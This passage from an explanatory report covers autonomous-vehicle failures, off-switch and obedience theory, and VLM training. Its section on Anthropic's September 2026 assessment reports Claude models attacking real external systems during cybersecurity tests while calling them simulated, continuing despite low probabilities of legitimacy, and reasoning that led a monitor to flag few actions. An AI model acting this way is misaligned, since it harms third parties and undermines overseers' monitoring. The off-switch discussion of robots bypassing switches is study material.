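On the day it sent that letter, NHTSA also closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests false braking did less harm in those cars than people had feared, which weakens the case for tolerating missed hazards to avoid false braking. But the inquiry wasn't about fog or glare, so it can't show where Tesla should set the threshold.

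Tesla may have defended itself more fully in documents that the public can't read. For example, it requested confidential treatment for one entire response, so the public can see only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

### Whether disagreeing sensors make a car less safe

Most other developers of self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Uber's chief executive said in 2025 that he thought this was the right approach, but that he could be proved wrong. According to Teslarati, Musk replied that the extra sensors reduce safety and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

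Musk had made a narrower argument in private messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Lambert disputes this in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), and says he pointed Musk to high-resolution radars that were already available.

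An ideal observer adds up the evidence from both sensors rather than choosing between them. In the invented example, suppose that a radar also reports an object, and that such a report is 20 times more likely if there is a car ahead than if there isn't. The table shows the probability that the software would then calculate for a car being there.

| Conditions | Camera detects nothing, no radar | Camera detects nothing, radar reports an object |
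|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Glare that the software has detected | 1.8% | 27% |
| Glare that the software has missed | 0.02% | 0.4% |

In clear weather, the camera should outweigh the radar, and the car needn't brake hard because the radar reading is probably false. In glare, a 27% chance of a car is a good reason to slow down. The last row supports part of Musk's argument, because software that gives a blinded camera too much weight will reject a correct radar reading. But the disagreement can also help the software detect that the camera is blinded, and a car with only cameras lacks this evidence. If the radar keeps reporting an object that the camera should easily detect, the software has a reason to check the camera or alert the driver.

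The benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. Fog that obscures one camera would also obscure a second, but it affects radar much less. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* says Tesla's approach was controversial because it lost this backup. By contrast, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, that lidar and radar matter for safety "under all conditions".

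More evidence can't make an ideal observer worse off on average, but it can harm a real system that weighs the evidence badly. Musk's claim that ordinary radar made Teslas less safe could therefore be true. To test it, Tesla would need to compare how the same cars perform with and without radar, including in fog and glare.

Tesla may have some of that evidence. It gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. The title suggests as much, but the document isn't public, so we don't know what Tesla tested or found.

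### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's car had all three kinds of sensor. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was driving itself along a street in Tempe at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, began to walk her bicycle across at a point with no crosswalk. The car struck and killed her.

This timeline combines the NTSB's final report with *Blind Spot*, an account of the software's last decisions.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
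|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The label changes repeatedly, and includes "unknown object" and "bicyclist". |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her as if she were stationary. |
| 1.2 | The software has determined that a collision is imminent, but doesn't brake. |
| 0.2 | It alerts the operator that it is starting a controlled slowdown. |
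| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres, so the detection came in time, but the software predicted her movements poorly.

The changing labels were part of the reason. To work out that something is crossing a road, software has to compare the object's current position with its earlier ones. Each time Uber's software changed the label, it lost the history of Herzberg's movement and had to rely on assumptions about how objects with the new label normally behave.

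Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 against an object beside the road crossing, and each half-second of movement towards the car's lane is independent evidence favouring crossing by 3 to 1. After five observations, the combined evidence favours crossing by 243 to 1, which makes crossing more likely than not. But if the object's label changes after every two observations and the software discards the evidence each time, the evidence never exceeds 9 to 1. The odds then stay at least 11 to 1 against crossing, however long the software watches.

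Uber's software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive reports that this was why it neither classified Herzberg as a pedestrian nor predicted that she would cross. (The article also lists "pedestrian" among the changing labels, but the NTSB found that the software never classified her correctly.) It is reasonable to expect fewer people to cross away from a crosswalk, but Uber in effect set the probability to zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero.

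The last problem was a built-in one-second delay before emergency braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software held back its braking after recognising an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was therefore designed as if a sudden alarm was probably false, even after it had tracked a real person for more than five seconds.

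The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. A rough calculation suggests that braking hard from 1.2 seconds before impact could have reduced the speed at impact from about 40 mph to 10 mph, or to just under 20 mph if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, which the NTSB found removed a layer of safety. Those systems would have provided a separate check using different rules. Uber made them available again after the crash. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). At that distance, about a third of full braking force would have been enough to stop the car. But Uber made that assessment after it knew which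 case the software had to handle, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor management of safety risks and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. The car's design relied on the operator to notice the software's mistakes but did not ensure that she was watching.

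KPBS (2019) reports that the car combined data from radar, lidar and a camera. This limits the argument for a second sensor. Extra sensors can help software detect an object, but they won't help if the software then discards the object's history or rules out what the object is doing.

### Driving models tested without a clear image

Researchers can study language priors more directly in vision-language models (VLMs) for driving, because they can remove the camera image and see how well the model still answers. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called DriveBench, which has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs about perception, prediction, planning and the car's behaviour. The questions come in 17 settings, including clean images, damaged images, and text with no image.

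The VLMs often gave plausible answers even without a usable image. A person who read only the answer couldn't tell that the model hadn't been able to see the road. This resembles the Tesla crashes, in which the car kept driving normally and the driver had little or no warning.

However, models can score highly without an image partly because one answer is correct so often. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) points out that "Going Straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always gave that answer would get 786 right and the other 214 wrong. A model that used the image and was right 75% of the time on both kinds of question would score only 750, but it would get about 160 of those 214 right and so be far safer at a junction.

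"Going Straight" is the best guess when there is no image, so an ideal observer forced to choose would pick it too. The mistake is presenting this guess as an observation. A multiple-choice test with no "can't tell" option makes this worse, because a model that reports having no view of the road scores lower than one that guesses.

Newer benchmarks test the path a model plans as well as its answers. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes two of them. RoboDriveBench gives damaged images to driving models that output a path. Bench2Drive-Robust lets the car's actions affect what happens next, and tests failures in the camera stream, errors in the car's information about its own movement, and delays in its controls. *Hidden Hazards* itself controls where in the camera's view the damage falls, which is useful because a blur that may do nothing over empty sky could be fatal over a pedestrian.

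*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) includes an example of how abruptly a driving model can fail. In one scene, a comparison model's planning score fell from 94.42 out of 100 with a clean image to 86.37 with a blur radius of 5. At a radius of 6, its planned path left the drivable area. A second model, DriveBase+, scored between 91.45 and 94.91 at every level of blur. The benchmark's rule for choosing this scene required the first model to fail at high blur and the second to succeed, so the example can't show how often either happens. But a plan can look nearly normal just before it becomes dangerous, so software that waits for its plans to deteriorate before warning the driver could warn too late, even if it checks them constantly.

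For the Tesla problem, it would be more useful to measure whether a model can tell what it cannot see. ObsDriveBench, a July 2026 benchmark cited in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), addresses this by testing driving models' "observability awareness" in bad weather.

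## When to act, hedge, ask or defer

A self-driving car that detects fog on its cameras has to choose between driving on, slowing down, asking someone and pulling over. The choice depends on both how uncertain the car is and how bad a mistake would be, because the same doubt matters more when a mistake could kill somebody. Comparing the expected loss from each option takes both into account.

### Comparing expected costs

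For each response, the system lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the probability of each state by the cost of the response in that state, and adds up the results:

expected cost of a response = P(state 1) × cost in state 1 + P(state 2) × cost in state 2 + …

It then chooses the response with the lowest total. Suppose that a car has stopped for a school bus and is 95% sure that the bus's signals are active. Passing a bus with active signals costs 1,000 on average, because it will occasionally kill a child. Waiting when the signals are off costs 1. The other two outcomes cost nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

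| Response | Signals active (95%) | Signals off (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

The car should pass only if the odds that the signals are active are lower than the ratio of the harm from a needless wait to the harm from a wrong pass. Here that ratio is 1 to 1,000, so the probability that the signals are active must be below about 0.1%.

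Now a remote helper, who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, tells the car that the signals are off. Based on the car's own evidence, the odds are 19 to 1 that they are active. The helper's answer is 19 times as likely if they are off (95%) as if they are active (5%). If the car's errors and the helper's are independent, the helper's answer cancels out the car's evidence, and the chance that the signals are active falls to 50%. Passing then has an expected loss of 500, and waiting 0.5. At 50%, the car should wait whenever a wrong pass is worse than a needless wait, so the exact figure of 1,000 for a wrong pass hardly matters.

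Software could mistakenly put the chance that the signals are active at only 5% because the helper is right 95% of the time. This ignores the car's own evidence. Even at 5%, passing would have an expected loss of 50 and waiting 0.95, so the car should still wait.

### A helper with a worse picture, or the same one

The helper's answer is weaker evidence if the helper has a worse view. It may be weaker still if the helper is looking at the car's own camera images. The table shows the chance that the signals are active after a helper reports that they are off.

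| Helper | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| Stands beside the bus, errs once in 1,000 answers | 1.9% |
| Has a separate view, errs 5% of the time | 50% |
| Has a worse separate view, errs 20% of the time | 83% |
| Sees the car's images, which account for half of the car's doubt | 66% |
| Sees the car's images, which account for all of the car's doubt | 95% |

In the last two rows, the helper misreports what the images show 5% of the time. The car's 5% doubt may come from misleading images, for example when sunlight on a lamp looks like a flashing signal, or from software that misread good images. A helper who sees the same images can correct the software's misreading but can't tell that an image is misleading, so the helper's answer adds nothing if all the doubt comes from misleading images.

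The car should wait in every row, including the first, where 1.9% is well above the 0.1% cut-off. But the cut-off is only useful if the car can estimate small probabilities accurately. A car that puts the chance at 0.05% when it is really 0.5% will pass when it should wait.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the system does. At 95%, the car waits whatever this helper tells it, since "yes" would raise the chance to 99.7% and "no" would lower it to 50%, which is still high enough to wait. Asking takes the helper's time, and the software might mishandle the reply. On these numbers, if the Waymo in Austin's software had detected the signals clearly, the car had no reason to ask.

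If a helper errs 5% of the time, the helper's answer can change the decision only when the car's initial probability that the signals are active is between about 0.005% and 1.9%. At 1%, a car that doesn't ask should wait, with an expected loss of 0.99. If it asks, passes on "no" and waits on "yes", the expected loss is about 0.55. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question itself adds a loss of less than 0.44, a little under half the loss from a needless wait.

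Asking for help takes the helper's time and delays the task, and during the San Francisco blackout the delay grew as more cars joined the queue. Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when a robot should ask, controls how often the right option stays on the list but doesn't take account of how much harm each mistake would do, so an owner would have to set a stricter cut-off for hot pans than for mugs.

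Deferring also has an expected loss, which depends on how often the other party would be wrong and how badly. Hospital systems that learn when to hand over a case use past records to estimate how often the other party would be wrong. A system should defer if the expected loss from deferring, plus the loss from the handover itself, is lower than the expected loss from deciding for itself with the other party's answer as one piece of evidence.

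Whether the system can undo an act also matters. A car can't undo passing a bus, but if it waits, it can still pass a few seconds later, and by then the driver may have withdrawn the stop arms. Waiting is a good hedge here because the delay is short and brings new evidence. The photo archive's software, by contrast, can record "five legs" on fairly weak evidence if it keeps the old entry, because correcting a mistake would only require restoring that entry.

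When stopping causes serious problems, as it did when the cars blocked San Francisco's streets, the rule can favour moving on carefully, even with more doubt than would have been acceptable beside the bus.

### The off-switch game

The helper in the bus example might not be able to judge the facts any better than the car. But a person usually knows more than a machine about what she wants, and the best-known theoretical argument for deference starts from that premise.

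*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure how much she would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to her.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. By waiting, the robot learns from her choice whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

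The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. This table extends the example to a human who makes the wrong choice at random some of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

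A more confident robot tolerates less human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

advantage of waiting = σ² × *s* − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. The human's sensitivity, *s*, is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's value. P(correction) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is unsure and her choices track what is good for her, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and she is likely to choose wrongly. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

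To solve this, designers have to make a robot's uncertainty accurate, because a robot that is as unsure as possible would be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

In the original game, the robot also loses nothing by waiting and can learn only from the human's choice. If it had another source of information, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

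### When each side knows something different

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, which makes the game much more like the case of a car consulting a remote agent.

In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

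| Computer | Value of running code for 1.0 | Value of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0. So the best AI sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person who shares its goals, because it has information she lacks.

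If the AI could tell her which version the code was for, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But partial fixes, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, can lead the best AI to defer less often.

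This is a reason for a car that consults a remote agent to send the relevant images along with its own reading of them. But a reading shown too early could sway the agent, as wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists. The software could therefore collect the agent's answer first and, only if it differs from the car's reading, show that reading and ask the agent to look again.

### Obedience with a wrong model of the owner

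People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants and does whatever best fits its estimate. The paper proves that if the robot has a correct model of its owner, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the owner ever gives a wrong order. This gain comes entirely from disobeying, and as the robot learns more, it ends up following only the orders that are best.

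But robots won't have a correct model. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some features that mattered to the owner out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a kitchen robot's model covers only the colour of mugs and how far away they are. Its owner asks for the far mug because the near one is cracked. The robot can't represent cracks, so it concludes that she has made a mistake and brings the near one. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed.

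They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. Their robot infers the preferences that make its owner's orders most likely. Some set of preferences will usually explain a single order, so the robot can be expected to follow almost any first order. It obeys for a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and records whether it would have followed each order had it come first. If it would often have refused, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. This check improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

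Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

### Deferring on a fact and stopping on request

In both theories, the human has special knowledge of her own preferences. A remote agent has no such advantage in knowing whether a stop arm is out, so its report is only one more piece of evidence.

A request to stop needs different treatment, because the person may have noticed something the system can't detect, and stopping usually does little harm. Stopping also makes sense even if she turns out to be wrong, because a system that may refuse whenever it is confident will also refuse when it is confidently wrong. The off-switch game doesn't remove this danger, since a robot that is confident enough will bypass a person who sometimes errs. A fixed rule to stop when an authorised person asks protects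 against the robot's overconfidence as well as its uncertainty.

Under such a rule, someone could stop a system for a bad reason. Milli and colleagues point out that a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The rule therefore has to specify who may stop the system and what counts as a safe stop. On a busy road, a safe stop might mean pulling over instead of braking in the lane.

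The system can also stop without changing its conclusion. A car told to stay behind a bus can stay there and still record that it reads the signals as off. For school buses, the software could treat "wait" from an agent as an order and "go" as evidence. The agent's answer in Austin amounted to "go", so under this rule the software would have treated it as evidence.

### What developers tell their models

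The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

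In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the previous one. Under the spec, a model that gets an ambiguous request should try to cover each reading, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It should also check with the person if it expects they might regret the request, but it may not treat its prediction of their decision as the decision itself. This rules out the robot that Milli and colleagues favour in the long run and is close to their advice for the meantime.

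OpenAI also wants its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to state any disagreement openly. A model can therefore stop when told to and still say that it disagrees. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models in use do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

The guidance also covers text that a model finds in its inputs. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with malicious instructions hidden in websites, and the new version names manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. An agent can treat such text as evidence without treating it as an order. For example, if someone has taped a sign to a bus that reads "signals broken, please pass", a car can consider the sign when estimating whether the signals work, but it has no duty to obey it.

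Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. It is easier to check a model against rules, but good character is supposed to carry over to situations the rules don't cover.

Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model that suspects it is in a test should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task's description calls it a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can do just as much harm.

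### Models that took real systems for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Although the models were reading text from their tools rather than pictures, they faced a similar conflict, because what they observed contradicted a false premise in their instructions.

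Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers showed its tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the task itself, the model had clearly made that judgment at only 1% of its steps.

This comparison makes the model look somewhat worse than it was. The rest of the task, which the copies hadn't seen, gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. An ideal observer would also have started with a strong prior that it was in one. A good enough replica of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so a model that takes the possibility of a perfect replica seriously can explain away almost anything. But Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to find out whether its environment was real, and it treated some signs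 of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

Deciding whether to continue was much easier than working out what was real. At one point in a replay, researchers asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. Suppose that abandoning an exercise is a loss of 1 and harming a real outsider is a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from continuing is 50 at 5% and still 10 at 1%. The expected loss from stopping is less than 1 in both cases, so by its own estimate the model should have stopped.

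Stronger evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real system led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated alternative.

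Claude Opus 4.7 made a different doubtful assumption. It recognised that its target belonged to a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the model still engaged with the target in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. More evidence helps only if it bears on the assumption behind the action. When the researchers asked the model who had authorised it to test a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

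The models also behaved better when they had an acceptable way to end the task. An internal research model had lost access to its assigned target because the test environment had shut the target down. In replays where the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of discovering the problem. When it had already started debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten steps in only 40% of replays. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It could still have stopped and done nothing, so the broken command only partly excuses it.

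A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This suggests that software should check permission just before any step the model can't undo, rather than rely on a warning at the start of a task that may run for thousands of steps.

Training that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one with this penalty because its employees found that version much more usable. The released version also lacked some of the training meant to teach it appropriate limits, so nobody can tell how much the penalty mattered.

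The model's reasoning misled a second system too. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the actions and their results. A monitor could therefore judge the actions before reading the reasoning, the same order that Pesapane recommends to radiologists.

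## Training a model to respond well to a conflict

The expected-cost rule works only if the model has a sound estimate of what the image shows. The model therefore has to learn both to use the image, so that a fifth leg changes its estimate, and to choose a sensible response, such as answering, asking or abstaining. Training one skill doesn't teach the other. A model that counts legs perfectly may still guess when the picture is blank. It may also learn to abstain whenever a question looks odd, without using the picture.

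### Why ordinary training lets a model ignore the picture

Developers usually train a VLM to give the right answer a high probability by reducing a loss equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best model that ignores the picture has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly the amount of information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known.

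Training can reward a model very little for looking at a picture when the picture usually shows what the model expects. Suppose 98% of the dogs in the training set have four legs, the rest have five, and the picture always shows which. A model that ignores the picture and gives "four" a probability of 98% has an average loss of about 0.10, compared with 0 for a model that counts the legs. If half the dogs had five legs, looking at the picture would reduce the loss by 0.69, about seven times as much.

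Robots can learn to ignore instructions for the same reason. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that never received instructions in training and still completed 44.6% of a set of simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The scene nearly always determined the task, so the instructions added little. The robot arms that repeated a familiar task whatever the instruction may have learned to do so in this way.

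### Contrastive decoding

An early remedy changed how the model produces its answer and left its training alone. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the original picture and on a distorted copy, then combines the two scores for each possible token:

contrastive score = (1 + α) × score with the original − α × score with the distorted copy

A token's score increases if it depends on the original picture, and α sets the size of the increase. Fang and colleagues used the same formula, with ω equal to 1 + α, to exaggerate the effect of an instruction on a robot arm.

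If the distorted copy contains no usable information, setting α to 1 counts the picture's evidence twice. That helps a model that gives pictures too little weight but harms one that weighs them correctly. For the murky photograph, "four" was the better answer, with a probability of 71%. Counting the picture twice turns its 20 to 1 evidence for "five" into 400 to 1. This outweighs the prior of 49 to 1 for "four", so the model answers "five" with odds of about 8 to 1.

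The method also roughly doubles the computation, and it can't recover a detail the model never registered. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified attention heads, which also needs no training, but this left most conflicts uncorrected.

### Preference training on altered pictures

Preference training gives a model two options and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To teach a model to use pictures, the options can be the same answer with two different pictures. Take the answer "five", the picture of the five-legged dog and the unaltered original:

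loss = −log σ(β × [gain with the altered picture − gain with the original])

The gain is how much training has raised the log-probability of "five" for that picture. β scales the difference between the two gains, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the model learns to say "five" more often regardless of the picture, both gains rise equally, so their difference stays at zero and the loss at log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls only if the picture affects the answer.

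However, the model can also reduce this loss by making "five" less likely for the original picture, without learning anything about the altered one. To counter this, developers can add the reverse pair, which trains the model to prefer "four" with the original, and keep training on ordinary answers.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar loss, which compares the right picture for a question with several wrong ones. They proved that a model that ignores the picture cannot minimise the sum of this loss and the ordinary one. In practice, adding the loss barely changed how often the model answered questions about blank or unrelated pictures. The model learned that one picture fits a question better than another, but not what to say when no picture fits.

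### PAPO and its successors

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them against the known answer. A common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model got it from the picture or from habit. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 errors by a model trained this way and found that 67% came from misreading the picture.

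Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for depending on the picture. It hides a large share of the picture, such as 60% of its patches, and measures how much the model's probabilities change:

objective = GRPO objective + γ × D(full picture, masked picture) − entropy penalties

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a model gives "five" a probability of 80% and "four" 20% with the full picture, and the reverse with the masked one, D is 0.83. If the probabilities are the same for both pictures, D is 0. D has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it without getting better at reading pictures, and its performance can collapse. The entropy penalties discourage this by keeping the model's outputs from becoming random.

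Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models on ViRL39K, a set of picture-based reasoning questions. PAPO's gains were largest on tests where the question gives few clues about the picture. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a counting test rose from 74% to 90%.

Hiding part of a picture doesn't always remove something the model needs. *SIVA-RL* (Tang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) blacked out the pictures for 906 questions that a model had answered correctly, and the model still got 32% right. Its training method therefore checks the effect of each edit. It copies patches of the picture over other patches, and a frozen copy of the model answers the question with the original picture and with the edited one. Training then pushes the model's outputs for the two versions apart if the edit made the answers worse, and keeps them close together if it made little difference.

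Both papers used the same starting models, training questions and nine test scores, so their average accuracies are comparable. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model size and basic method | Basic method alone | With PAPO | With SIVA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| 7 billion, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 63.3% |

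The gains of about 8 points in the last row are misleading because the model trained with DAPO alone collapsed late in training. PAPO's headline relative gain of 17.5% comes from that row. Its other gains here are 2 to 3 points.

SIVA-RL could also reinforce the habit it is meant to break. If a model answers "four" out of habit when asked how many legs an ordinary dog has, scrambling the legs in the image won't change its answer, and the method will then train the model to keep that answer stable. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a stable answer can come from a language prior.

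*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps PAPO's masked picture and adds a noisy one, which should not change the model's output. On medical questions, its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 76.4%, compared with 72.4% for PAPO and 70.4% for GRPO. The training questions came from the same four collections as the test questions, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do on other hospitals' images. The noise is meant to preserve the picture's meaning, but if it hid a thin fracture, this training would teach the model to stay equally certain when it should become less certain.

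*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) hides only the regions that the model attended to when producing each response, so two responses with the same answer can earn different rewards. This is more precise than hiding patches at random, but attention is an imperfect measure of what a model used.

### Questions that require looking

A higher score after training on pictures doesn't prove that a model learned from them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) trained models on geometry questions with every picture replaced by a plain grey rectangle, then tested them with the real pictures. The smaller model still improved about half as much as it did when trained with the real pictures, and the larger one nearly four-fifths as much.

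Longer training on real pictures did some harm. Over 400 steps, the smaller model's accuracy on geometry rose from 18% to about 44%, but its accuracy at finding a named point on a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 46% to 41%.

Ye and colleagues then kept the reward the same and changed the questions. They drew plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another that differed in one fact. In one pair, the lowest point moved from (−1, −1) to (6, −1). This changed the correct answer from −1 to 6, so a model that answered from habit could not get both right.

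After 100 training steps on plots with 8 or 12 points, the larger model's accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a matched comparison after 30 steps, training on grey rectangles produced almost none of the gain. The part of the model that encodes pictures didn't change during training, so the model learned to make better use of information it already received.

This effect was weaker when the training prompts included captions that contained the answer. The model still earned nearly full reward in training, but its accuracy on new plots without captions rose by only 12 points, compared with 32 points when it trained without captions. The accurate captions had let it earn the reward without learning to search the plot.

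These results are the best evidence that training can teach a model to look at what it is shown, but they come from plots of points, none of which came with a false passage.

### Teaching a robot to say what is missing

A robot that uses its cameras well still needs a way to respond when the red mug isn't there. Hou and colleagues found that telling standard VLAs to check an instruction's premises didn't reliably help. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) instead trained this behaviour into a VLA that can produce text as well as movements, using a method they call Instruct-Verify-and-Act.

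The training data came from nine simulated tasks, with 800 recorded runs of each. About 65% of the runs had a plausible but false instruction at 10% of their steps, such as "close the blue safe" when the scene contained a jar. The model learned to reply that it couldn't see a safe and to ask whether the person meant the jar. Another 20% or so had absurd instructions, such as "open the top elephant". For these, the model learned to say that it couldn't find an elephant and then stop.

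| | Trained on false premises | Trained only on valid instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Handled plausible false instructions correctly | 100% | 0% |
| Handled absurd instructions correctly | 96% | 0% |
| Completed valid tasks | 43% | 39% |

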